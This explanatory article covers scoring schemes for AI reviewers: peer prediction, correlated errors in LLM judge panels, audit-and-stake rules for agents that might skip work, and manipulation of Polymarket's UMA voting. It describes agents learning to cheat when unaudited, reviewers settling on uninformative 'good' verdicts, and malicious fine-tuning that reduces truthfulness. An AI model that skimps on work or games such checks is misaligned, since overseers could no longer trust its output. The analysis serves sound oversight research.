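Suppose reviewers call 10% of all work bad. When one reviewer finds a flaw, the chance that a second reviewer says "bad" rises to 20%. When the first finds none, that chance falls to about 8.9%. The reviewer who found the subtle flaw can expect the following scores, calculated with natural logarithms.

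| Her verdict | Score if the other says "bad" (20%) | Score if the other says "good" (80%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| "Good" | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

She still expects the other reviewer to contradict her, but she now earns more by being honest. Agreeing on "good" earns almost nothing because everyone expected "good", while agreeing on "bad" is rare and earns a lot.

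The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, uses the same idea but doesn't require the system to know these probabilities. Each reviewer gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the others will give each verdict. A verdict scores well if it is more common than reviewers predicted. If they predict that 10% will say "bad" and 20% do, "bad" scores log(20/10), or 0.69, and "good" scores −0.12. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Finding a flaw is a sign that others may have found it too, so a reviewer who finds one should expect "bad" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

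Both methods need strong assumptions. Reviewers must share starting beliefs about how common each verdict is and how one verdict bears on another, so that they differ only in what they noticed. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove that a large and diverse pool of participants can roughly make up for differences in these beliefs. Prelec's method also needs many respondents. And a reviewer who stands to gain from a particular result, such as the owner of a rival agent, may earn more by lying than from the score.

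Even with these assumptions, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If everyone always says "good", verdicts predict nothing and all reviewers score zero, but no single reviewer can do better by reporting a flaw. Qiu and colleagues prove that no other stable outcome pays more than honesty in their model. That gives reviewers some reason to be honest, unless the effort of reading the work outweighs what they would earn. Outside the model, reviewers might do even better if they all judged something easier, such as the work's length, because their verdicts would then predict one another almost perfectly.

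Qiu and colleagues also used the scores as a training reward. Malicious fine-tuning had made a version of Llama 3.1 8B less truthful, and training it on the scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model about one sixtieth its size calculated the scores. This shows that peer prediction can improve a model through training, but not that it would restrain someone who owns a reviewing agent and has money at stake.

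### Reviewers that share their mistakes

A panel of AI reviewers may include several copies of one model. Take five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If three of them are copies that always vote alike, they always form the majority, which is then right only 80% of the time. Each of the other two reviewers would also lose money in the 16% of cases where it is right and the copies are wrong. Peer prediction has the same weakness, because one copy's verdict perfectly predicts another's, mistakes included.

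Different models share mistakes as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better, using pairs where the right choice was known. They estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. Five small open models, each used with two different prompts, made a panel of ten. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

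Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When one of them is wrong, the others are often wrong too, so their agreement is weak protection against error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying architecture. But hiring reviewers from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adding five small models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared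 with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, so a more diverse panel isn't always more accurate.

Stakes can't correct shared mistakes, because the reviewers who make them are voting honestly. Paying for consensus may even spread these mistakes, since an owner who wants to match the majority has a good reason to run the same model as everyone else. An owner whose unusual model catches errors that others miss will lose money.

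Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes a panel's members share. *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests checking an approval against outside evidence when there is a high risk that the judges are making the same mistake. The proofs in *TRUST* assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not and suggest using several model families.

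### How much auditing a stake can replace

Random audits avoid these problems if the auditor can establish the truth. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, studied them in a market where computer operators carry out AI jobs and may skip part of the work. They are workers rather than reviewers, but a lazy reviewer faces the same choice. If an audit happens with probability p and costs a cheat both the payment R and the whole stake S, cheating doesn't pay when

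p × (R + S) > saving from cheating

In their typical case, the work costs 60% of the payment and cheating avoids 80% of that cost, so a cheat saves 48% of the payment. If one job in ten is audited, the stake has to exceed 0.48 / 0.1 − 1, or 3.8 times the payment. If one job in 20 is audited, it has to exceed 8.6 times the payment. The required stake is smaller if cheats also lose future business through a worse reputation.

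The researchers then simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds. Each agent kept a running estimate of what honesty and cheating had earned it, and usually chose whichever had the higher estimate.

| Conditions | Share of agents acting honestly at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits, stakes or reputation | 1.2% |
| Every job audited, with stakes | 98.8% |
| 10% of jobs audited, with stakes | 89.1% |
| 10% of jobs audited, with stakes and reputation | 95.7% |

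The first two figures are as extreme as the simulation allowed, because agents still chose at random about 2.4% of the time in the last round, and those choices were split evenly between cheating and honesty. So practically every agent had learned to cheat when there were no checks and to be honest when everything was checked. When one job in ten was audited, reputation closed about two thirds of the remaining gap. Shi and colleagues estimate that it had the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to about 14%.

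These agents were simple learning programs that adjusted their behaviour after every payment or fine, which a language model doesn't do by itself. The audits were also always correct, which is reasonable to assume for a computation the auditor can repeat, but much less so for a review of business advice.

### Voters with money on the result

The best-documented staked votes decide bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people wager on events such as elections. Polymarket relies on a system called UMA to decide who won. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure:

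1. Somebody proposes a result and posts a bond.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the result stands.
3. If somebody does, holders of UMA's tokens vote in secret over two to four days.
4. The system slashes those who voted incorrectly.

Only about 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, so the system rarely needs the expensive vote. As in *TRUST*, voters do best by agreeing with the majority. Kleros, an online arbitration service, pays its jurors on a similar principle.

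Penalties can't make voters find the right answer to a badly written question, and some disputes have no obvious answer for them to settle on. In July 2025, *Wired* reported a revolt among Polymarket users over a bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a bet whose rules allowed only one winner of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, a title that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi ended up sharing.

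Concentrated voting power is a more serious problem. *SoK* found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result. If a large holder openly backs a false result, smaller voters may be afraid to vote for the truth because they will lose money if the false result wins. *SoK* gives the example of a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to a report in The Block cited in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026). *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) also describes control by a few large holders as a risk that has already materialised on Polymarket.

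UMA's designers intended corruption to cost more than anyone could gain from it. But voters can bet on the results they vote on, and a bet may be worth far more than the penalty. Suppose a token holder will win $1 million if voters approve a false result and lose $100,000 if they reject it. Pushing the false result pays on average if it has more than about a 9% chance of success. If it succeeds, the system slashes the honest voters instead of him. *SoK* adds that successful attacks may lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

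*Reputation markets* (2008) reached a more hopeful conclusion in a theoretical model where people earn money by assessing the quality of content. Manipulators lose money to other users, even if they take new names. But the losses deter manipulators only if a false reputation is worth less to them than the money they would lose, and it might be worth much more to the owner of an AI agent competing for large contracts.
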